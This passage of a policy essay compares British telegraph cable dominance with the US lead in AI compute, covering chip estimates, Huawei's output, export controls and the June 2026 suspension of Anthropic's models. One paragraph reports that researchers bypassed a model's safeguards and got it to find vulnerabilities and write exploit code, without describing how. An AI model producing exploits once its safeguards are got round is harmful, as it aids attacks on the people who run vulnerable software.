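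Commercial motives and threats both mattered. A 10% increase in traffic went with 3% to 5% more new cable. One additional dispute went with about 6% more (the estimate of b was 0.058), and a rise in disputes of one standard deviation, a measure of how much their number usually varied, went with roughly 60% more.

A more detailed regression covered what each of twelve major cable-owning powers built in each corridor. It grouped the powers by how far their foreign policy was from that of the leading power, which was Britain before 1939 and the United States afterwards, and excluded the leading power itself. Some versions also controlled for each country's population and economic output.

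When worldwide threats rose by one standard deviation, or about 8.3 disputes, states on good terms with the leading power built about 47% more cable, and states on bad terms built about 122% more. These figures come from exp(0.046 × 8.3) − 1 and exp(0.096 × 8.3) − 1. The second uses 0.096 because the model estimates an extra response of 0.050 for states on bad terms. There was no clear sign that bad relations led states to build more when worldwide threats were few.

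### Why this is not proof of cause

A link between threats and cable building does not prove that threats caused the building. The count of worldwide threats is the same for every country in a given year, so the regressions could reflect something else that rose everywhere at once. Colonial expansion is one candidate, since it led to disputes between empires and gave them more places to connect. The corridor trends remove only steady changes, so they wouldn't fully account for a burst of expansion.

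The gap between friendly and unfriendly states is better evidence. A worldwide boom should have encouraged both groups to build, so it can't easily explain why one group responded so much more. The groups may still have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. For example, Germany's relations with Britain were worsening before 1914, but Germany was also acquiring a cable industry, which would have made building easier anyway.

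A threat of force is also different from a refusal of service. The regressions count military disputes whether or not anyone interfered with a cable, and they combine the telegraph, telephone and internet eras. They support the general claim that states build more cable in tense times, especially if they distrust the leader. The evidence for the narrower claim that British denial drove rivals to build is mostly the timing and what politicians said.

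The timing doesn't fit Headrick's explanation perfectly. A French company had laid a cable of about 6,100 km from Brest to Cape Cod by the end of 1899, so planning for it must have begun before the Boer War. Ministers in Berlin and Paris gave more direct evidence when they said they wanted independent networks, although they were also asking for public money, and national security was a good argument for getting it. Even so, Headrick's explanation seems right for Germany and largely right for France, but the case that British denial drove American building is weak.

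### What the new cables could not do

The rivals' new cables did not displace the British network. In early 1900 the world had about 323,000 km of submarine cable, most of it held by companies based in Britain. According to lengths listed in the Journal télégraphique, the Eastern group laid at least 13,000 km between 1897 and 1899, more than twice the length of the new French Atlantic cable. Public money also went into the All Red Line, so rivals were trying to catch up with a network that was still growing.

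A rival could benefit without matching all this. One cable that avoided British territory was enough to keep some of the rival's messages away from a British censor, which would have been valuable in another war like the one in South Africa. It would have been much less useful in a war against Britain itself, because the Royal Navy could cut cables that were beyond the censor's reach, and the rival would need ships to repair them. In early 1900, France had four of the world's 43 cable ships, and Germany had only just launched its first.

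A 1911 British report, *Submarine Cable Communications in Times of War*, set out how Britain could intercept enemy messages, isolate rival powers and protect its own communications. By then, Germany had spent more than a decade building a network to escape British control. But its main cables to America and Spain ran through the English Channel, where the Royal Navy cut them in August 1914.

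## How large the lead in AI infrastructure is, and whether rivals can build their own

China is trying to build enough of its own AI chips and data centres to stop depending on the United States, as Germany tried after 1899 to build enough cables to stop depending on Britain. China still has a long way to go. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates the US share of the world's AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The estimates draw on customs records and domestic production figures.

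A 72% share is dominant but not a monopoly. It is close to Britain's estimated 65% share of telegraph messages in 1900, but the British figure included foreigners' messages, which Britain could read or stop. A chip in Texas adds to American capacity but gives the United States no hold over a country with its own chips.

### Why estimates run from 5 to 1 to 10 to 1

Estimates of the American advantage over China range from about 5 to 1 to about 10 to 1, mostly because people count different things.

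Nearly all of these figures are in H100-equivalents. To convert a chip, an analyst divides its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Epoch AI warns that this does not fully reflect real performance, which depends on the task. For example, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth (it moves data in and out of memory quickly), so it may be better than an H100 at running finished models.

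The H20 figures come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates that Chinese companies can use AI chips equivalent to 2.8 million H100s. Of that total, about 460,000 were legal imports, 450,000 were smuggled, 900,000 were Chinese-made, and just over a million were in data centres abroad that rented them to Chinese companies. The rented chips are the most uncertain, because cloud companies don't disclose them. The true total could be from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion article estimated the total from the computing power China's models need and reached almost the same figure, though with ranges this wide the agreement may be partly luck.

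The same article puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud companies with headquarters in the United States hold about 16 million of them. These figures produce quite different ratios, depending on which chips count as American and which as Chinese:

| Counted as American | Counted as Chinese | Shares of world total | Ratio |
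|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the United States | Chips in China | 72% and 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| Chips that American cloud companies own | Chips in China | 80% and 9% | about 9 to 1 |
| Chips that American cloud companies own | Chips in China, plus those Chinese companies rent abroad | 80% and 14% | about 6 to 1 |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk differ slightly on the share of chips located in China, and using Epoch AI's 10% would make the middle ratio 8 to 1. The writer Dan Wang gives a ratio of roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives 9 to 1, and Abiri's figure was about 10 to 1. Ratios of 9 or 10 to 1 are hard to reach if rented chips count as Chinese.

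China may soon have less access to rented chips. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes an American rule, announced on 16 November, against overseas data centres providing advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. If the rule works, the compute China can use will fall towards the 1.8 million H100-equivalents it has at home.

China is closer to the United States when only large clusters are counted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributed about 75% of the performance in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on such clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million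 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That uncertainty alone could shift a ratio of 7 to 1 to anywhere between about 5 to 1 and 9 to 1.

A national total is also a poor guide to what one laboratory can do. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI has 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek, one of China's best-known laboratories, has barely 1%. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. China could narrow that gap without making more chips by pooling those it has in one national project, though they are of many types and belong to many companies.

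### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most of the leading AI developers rent compute, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns against assuming that whoever owns the chips also uses them. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's site in New Carlisle and SpaceX's Colossus 1.

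The country where a data centre stands can inspect it, tax it or cut off its electricity, while the owner's home country can order the company to stop serving a customer. American cloud companies own about 80% of the world's compute, but only 72% is in the United States, so they probably keep at least a tenth of their chips abroad. That share may rise. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for five gigawatts of data centres in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and five in India. If American companies own the chips in these centres, the share of compute located in the United States could fall while the share owned by American companies stays the same.

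These companies also have their own interests, as Britain's Eastern group did. The biggest unknown in ChinaTalk's count of rented chips is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Oracle was probably earning good money there from a customer that Washington wanted to keep away from advanced chips.

### A lead that depends on allies

The United States could not build its AI infrastructure with domestic suppliers alone. Nvidia designs its chips in America, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that TSMC makes most of the chips in American data centres. TSMC prints the circuits with advanced lithography machines, which come almost exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML. The high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Joining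 the memory and the processor in one package is difficult, and the capacity to do it is also scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks processors, memory and packaging separately because a shortage of any of them can hold back the finished chip.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measures the lead of a group of countries instead of a single one. The group consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan and a few others. It dominates chips and cloud services, while China leads in energy and dominates critical raw materials and connected devices. The paper finds the two sides about equal in AI models. It rejects the idea that the United States can "lock in" its advantage alone, and argues that only a coalition can match the scale of China's production and home market.

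Britain had more direct control over cable inputs, because almost all the important factories were on the Thames. A British minister could have stopped a foreign government from buying cable by dealing with a few firms in London. To restrict AI inputs, an American official has to persuade the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies lose sales whenever they comply.

American officials have not always succeeded. To stack chips vertically, a factory needs machines that etch deep holes through silicon. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover the machines from Lam Research, an American firm, but not those from Tokyo Electron, its Japanese competitor. The controls don't cover any of the machines that bond chips together. Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

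The coalition also makes the lead harder to copy than Britain's was. After 1899, Germany needed a cable factory, some ships and a supply of gutta-percha, and it had the factory nearly ready within a year. China has to reproduce the best work of Dutch, Taiwanese, Korean, Japanese and American firms at the same time, and a failure in any part limits the rest. But a lead spread over several countries is also harder for any one government to control.

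### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made about 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and should sell 5.9 million in 2026. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each rated to do about a seventh as much arithmetic. Its total would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei would reach only 6%.

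A still lower estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is that Huawei's output is 1% to 2% of all American production, not just Nvidia's. David Feith cites it in a text for the Hudson Institute. But firms other than Huawei made a little over a fifth of China's domestic compute by ChinaTalk's count, so the country's total output may be about 5% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's chips are weaker partly because their transistors are larger. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own before 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits about 224 million. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared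 with 90% of TSMC's on a similar process.

In 2026, however, memory is the tighter limit. AI chips constantly move data in and out of memory, and ordinary memory is too slow for many tasks. Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use a slower kind that China can make in quantity. Another 430,000 will use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 will use newly smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 will have HBM made in China. The stockpile, which Chinese firms built in late 2024 just before American controls began, should run out this year.

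If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI explains this by splitting the gap into two factors:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much compute in total. By 2028, Chinese factories should have cut the memory gap to 11-fold, but Nvidia's better chips will then get nine times as much compute per gigabyte, so the total gap would still be about 100-fold. More memory helps Huawei, but its weaker processors then become the main problem. Even if Huawei had ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

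Huawei looks better on other measures. If its best chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300, and for some tasks bandwidth matters more than arithmetic. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its newest system is due to connect 8,192 chips, while a standard Nvidia rack connects 72. But every chip in the Nvidia rack can communicate with every other at full speed, and Huawei's system is too large to allow that. Data going between distant chips may be slowed by congested links, so programmers have to keep related work on nearby chips.

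Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. But Park (2026), in *Meituan’s LongCat-2.0 Was Trained Entirely on Chinese Chips*, reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, has since trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 Huawei chips. If so, China can already train a large model without American hardware, which matters more for its independence than its share of world production.

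China still needs enough chips to serve its users, though. In November 2026, DeepSeek's non-paying users reported that the service imposed daily limits and cut off long conversations. Lim attributes the limits to a shortage of computing power.

### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how far China has got in building its own AI infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates the site's size from satellite images, which show when builders finish each hall and when the cooling fans start to turn. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, draws 170 megawatts and has cost $6.4 billion. Its computing power is 7% of that at the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

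Builders cleared the land in October 2023, and the first hall opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents. Two more halls had opened by August 2026. Epoch AI expects the site to reach about 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

The largest AI data centre in the world in August 2024 was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size almost exactly two years later, but by then the record had grown more than tenfold. People can therefore describe the same gap as a short delay, since two years is not long in construction, or as an enormous difference in capacity.

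Horinger also seems to depend partly on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI thinks the site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and a teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. If Horinger's chips are similar, one of the best examples of China building its own AI infrastructure runs partly on parts from Taiwan and South Korea.

### China's advantage in electricity

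China has plenty of power for data centres. Wang reports that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. It also has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, while the United States has none. Solar and wind farms rarely run at full capacity, so not all of the new capacity is available at once, but AI needs only a small part of it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needs of all the world's AI chips at a little over ten gigawatts in January 2026.

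Cheap and plentiful power lets China run less efficient chips and build larger systems from them. American companies increasingly have chips but must wait for power, and Goujon and colleagues call electricity a core constraint on new data centres outside China. For now, though, a Chinese company that has power but no chips is worse off than an American company waiting to connect its chips to the grid. China's advantage in power will matter much more if it learns to make chips in large numbers.

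### Why the leader has to keep buying

Britain's old telegraph cables stayed useful for a long time as it added more, because even after decades of progress new cables were only a few times faster. AI chips become outdated much sooner. By January 2026, according to The Decoder, Nvidia's B300 was bringing in most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100, first sold in 2022, had fallen below 10% of it.

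Old chips still work, but they make up a shrinking share of the total, so past purchases protect a lead only briefly if a rival's stock grows quickly. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the United States stopped buying chips while China's stock grew at that rate, an American lead of 7 to 1 would shrink to about 2 to 1 after one year, and China would be ahead before the end of the second. China can't get enough chips to grow that fast today.

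The record for the largest data centre has changed hands just as quickly, usually within months. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026. Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held it.

Matching the American lead would be very expensive. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three. American companies also have more income to support this spending. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But American spending depends on investors who expect a profit. If they lost confidence, the United States could lose much of its lead without any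 Chinese breakthrough.

Older chips can remain useful after newer ones are released. The Institute for Progress compared Nvidia's Blackwell generation with the older H200. The two were nearly equal on many tasks that involve running models, and Blackwell was up to five times better on the tasks that suited it best. Training a model on a cluster of the older chips would cost about 50% more for the same result. A country with several million older chips could therefore remain a serious competitor for some years if it were willing to pay more.

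A rival that can't buy new chips falls behind just as fast as a leader that stops buying them. China can't rely on the chips it built up before the export controls, because they will soon be a small fraction of what competitors have. The contest therefore depends mainly on which side can keep making or buying more.

### The case that the gap will close after 2030

China's chips have improved quickly before. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in mid-2025. Epoch AI's more recent figure of about seven compares different chips on a different task, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The older figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the newer one is for 4-bit arithmetic, at which Nvidia's latest chips are especially fast. Huawei also made the processors in its new chip smaller,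 probably so that fewer would be defective.

Chinese memory production should grow much faster than Nvidia's supply. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But it would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output and close to the world's total stock at the start of 2026.

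In the longer term, Huawei plans to get round the lithography problem by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It hopes that by 2031 this will match the transistor density of the 1.4-nanometre processes TSMC is developing. Huawei can still buy many of the machines it needs for stacking, and China already has experience in chip packaging.

A stack works only if both layers work, and large chips are much more likely to have defects than small ones. If 70% of small phone chips work, about half of two-layer stacks will work (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). With the same density of defects, only 12% of very large AI chips would work, and little more than 1% of stacks made from them. Huawei is therefore starting with phones, and doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030.

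If China also builds its own advanced lithography machines, its electricity supply could become decisive. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argues in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* that China would then have "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, when American companies may be short of power. Several things would have to go right for China, but only a few of them go beyond what its industry has already done.

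### The case that it will widen

Nvidia's chips will keep improving while Huawei tries to catch up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about seven times to 17.5 times in 2027. Nvidia also plans to stack circuits and should do so in 2028, two years before Huawei and with much smaller transistors. TSMC and Nvidia's other suppliers are spending heavily too, and the three large memory makers plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei may catch up eventually, but probably not by 2030.

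Wang has changed his mind in the same direction. He used to think China was better placed in the long run because it had the electricity, researchers and industry, and lacked only chips. He now thinks the gap in compute is growing, and that Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to American ones. He also points to a weak Chinese economy and to founders who fear their own government. Beijing has made the chip shortage worse by pressing companies to buy domestic chips even when they would prefer Nvidia's.

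Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It projects that if Washington let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the gap would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027 and fall to between 5 to 1 and 3 to 1 by 2030. If Washington enforced strict controls, the gap would double from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1 in 2027. After that, the gap would depend mostly on Chinese production. It could reach 17 to 1 in 2030 if Chinese factories did badly, or fall back to 5 to 1 if they did well.

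Even in the scenario most favourable to China, the United States would have three times China's compute in 2030. Britain's Eastern group held most of its routes for two decades after foreign cable makers had caught up. The American lead in AI chips has not yet been tested in this way. The strict American controls that give China such a strong reason to end that lead began only in October 2022, so American dominance would have to continue until late 2032 to last a decade under them.

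## Denying others chips, cloud services and models

The United States can shut other countries out of AI infrastructure in three ways. It can block sales of chips and the machines that make them, stop data centres from renting out compute, or order companies to withhold their models. By the end of 2026 it had done all three, and the order to withhold models affected its allies as well as China.

### How each kind of exclusion works, and how fast

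The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets limits on chip performance, and anyone who wants to send a more powerful chip to China must apply for a licence. The rules also cover American chips sent from one foreign country to another, and many foreign chips that depend on American technology. Prosecutors often catch violations only after the chips have been shipped. Even a perfectly enforced ban would work slowly, because the buyer could keep using the chips it already had.

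Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer to have an effect. A factory can keep running the machines it has, but without new ones it struggles to move to a better process. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, these controls have kept SMIC at a 7-nanometre process, several years behind TSMC's best.

Rented compute is easier to take away, because the chips stay in the operator's data centre and the operator can close the account. But identifying the customer is difficult, because a Chinese company may rent through a foreign subsidiary. Governments also tend to give operators time to comply. An American rule of November 2026 gave existing data centres 90 days.

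Cutting off access to a model is the fastest kind of exclusion, but also the easiest to escape. The developer usually runs the model on servers it controls, so it can end a customer's access the same day. That customer can often switch to another model within hours, while a country that can't buy chipmaking machines may need a decade to replace them.

### Chip controls from 2022 to the H200 decision

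Early American controls applied to chipmaking equipment and to particular companies such as Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended them to all chips above certain specifications and made refusal the default for licences to export to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and extended them to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

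In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips across most of the world. It put countries from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia in a middle tier. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

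That announcement accidentally created a loophole. Companies were unsure whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed licences, and some subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's best chips without them, Quartz (2026) reported. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement had applied all along, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

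Policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. China then restricted imports of the same chip. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

From 15 January 2026, officials judged these sales case by case instead of presuming refusal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Exporters had to certify that American customers would still have enough chips, and a laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment. BIS also wanted a list of remote users from China and several other countries.

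The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March but then stopped because Beijing had not approved the imports. Beijing approved them in mid-March. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so Beijing had been holding up about 250,000 H100-equivalents while its own companies were short of compute.

### The Nvidia affair and the November rule

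Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the dispute that followed inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating since 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

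According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar et al., 2026), Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after eleven days. On 1 December he told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

During those eleven days, the government closed the largest legal gap in its controls. BIS (2026) issued the new rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries.

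Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. That is about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that share work count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work across several sites. Existing centres above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". AI chips become outdated quickly, so few operators could ignore a threat to their supply of new ones.

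The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, which should help American cloud companies against local competitors.

Congress may go further. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for China, tracking chips after sale, and making the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

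### How much got through

About a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025 had arrived illegally, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, but the range is wide.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two alleged schemes accounted for almost nine tenths of these. After adjusting for false claims and undetected smuggling, they arrived at about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each, and got 700,000.

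The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about the share of smuggling that comes to light, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Customs records offer some support for both results. Epoch AI found that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips together made up about half of the compute available to them. The controls were therefore much weaker in practice than on paper. But smuggled chips could still sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, and a company that rented chips abroad depended on a provider that Washington could act against.

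### Does denial slow China more than it spurs it?

Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls push China to make its own chips, and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American ones. Exports also bring in money. Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion of H20s before the 2025 restrictions.

Anthropic and many national-security hawks answer that the United States' lead in compute matters most during a short period, because AI systems may soon do most AI research. They add that American companies could safely slow down at a dangerous stage only if China had to slow down too. Both camps include companies with money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

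The projections by Rhodium Group of the American lead in 2030 help to test these arguments. Transactional control would let Chinese companies rent chips from the large American cloud companies, while strict control would stop that rental, suppress smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences:

| American policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional control | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
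| Strict control | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If the policy had no effect on Chinese production, strict control would clearly preserve a larger lead. In the worst case for strict control, it causes the fast growth in Chinese production, and transactional control would have kept growth slow. Even then, strict control would produce the larger lead in 2027 and both policies would end at 5 to 1 in 2030, so on these figures strict control would not backfire before 2030.

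Denial could still backfire later, because a Chinese chip industry that had grown quickly under pressure would probably keep growing after 2030. The ratios also leave out leverage. If China rented much of its compute from American companies, Washington could threaten to cut off that access, but the threat would disappear once China had enough chips of its own.

China's refusal to become dependent, however, weakens the case for keeping it dependent. It restricted the H20 after the United States had allowed its sale, and it delayed the H200. Beijing evidently expects that Washington could change its mind again, and the record since 2022 gives it good reason. A government that has seen the danger of relying on a rival may not be reassured when the rival offers to sell again. Germany, for example, kept building cables long after Britain had eased its Boer War censorship.

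British censorship interrupted Germany's messages but did nothing to stop Germany from building a cable factory. American controls give China a reason to make its own chips, but they also slow that effort by restricting the machines and memory it needs. That probably explains why Huawei's production is still so small after four years of controls, despite its funding and official support.

For the next few years, then, denial almost certainly slows China more than it speeds it up. Its effect in the 2030s is much less certain and depends on whether Chinese firms can learn to make chipmaking machines. People who expect AI to transform the balance of power by 2030 have good reason to accept the risk that denial eventually helps China, while those who expect a contest lasting decades have much less.

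Rhodium Group expects that US policy will probably fall between these two options, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. This could be worse for the United States than either option, since under half-enforced controls China would see the danger of depending on US chips and still get many of them.

### The model shutdown of June 2026

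In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that evening that the company was disabling both models for all customers. The order covered only foreigners, but the company complied by cutting off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

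The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

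Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, in a dispute over limits on how the company's models could be used. Some people therefore saw the order as retaliation. Whether or not it was, Rasser argues that the government had no trusted process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate response.

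Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a power to stop goods from reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the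 controls a week later.

The government was not held back here by the lack of domestic institutions that Farrell and Newman had seen as an obstacle to internet cut-offs. A single letter to one company was enough to get the models turned off, and they had been off for 11 days by the time a customer challenged it in court. The November rule on rented compute has a firmer legal basis, because it controls the supply of chips to the data centre instead of treating each use as an export.

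### How customers abroad reacted

Politicians in allied countries reacted with alarm. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a British MP complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation that depends on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight. Another candidate, Gabriel Attal, compared the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. *Why Does the Anthropic Restriction Make Sovereign AI Harder to Ignore* (New Space Economy, 2026) reports that the European Commission's spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

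The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign customers. The European AI Forum, an industry group, demanded a summit and priority for European products, which would also benefit its members.

The damage was small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable 5 and remained available, and that few European governments had built American models into essential services. Cyber defence was an exception, because Mythos 5 had no equal there. But people feared a longer cut-off once they relied on such models for more. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, described the dependence as "something that we have always known, but never really felt".

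British users lost access even though Britain belonged to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supplies, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Like the neutral countries that Britain's telegraph censors had inconvenienced in 1900, Britain had no part in the dispute.

### What dependent countries can do

A country that wants protection can build its own compute, pool resources with others, or align itself with the United States in return for a promise of access. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that without the means to develop leading models, mid-sized economies must choose between dependency and weakness.

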